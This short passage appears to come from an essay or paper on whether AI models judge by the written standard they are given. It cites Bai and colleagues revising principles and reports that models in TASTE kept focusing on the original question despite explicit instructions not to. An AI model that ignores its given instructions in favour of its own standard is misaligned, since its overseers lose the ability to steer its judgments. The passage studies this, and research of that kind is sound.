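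Changing the written standard is a more revealing test. If a model judges by the standard it was given, a new principle should change its verdicts in the intended direction without affecting unrelated ones. When Bai and colleagues rewrote their principles to discourage harsh replies, the assistant's behaviour seemed to improve. The models in *TASTE* were explicitly told not to focus on the original question but still focused on it, so at least part of their standard came from something other than the instructions.
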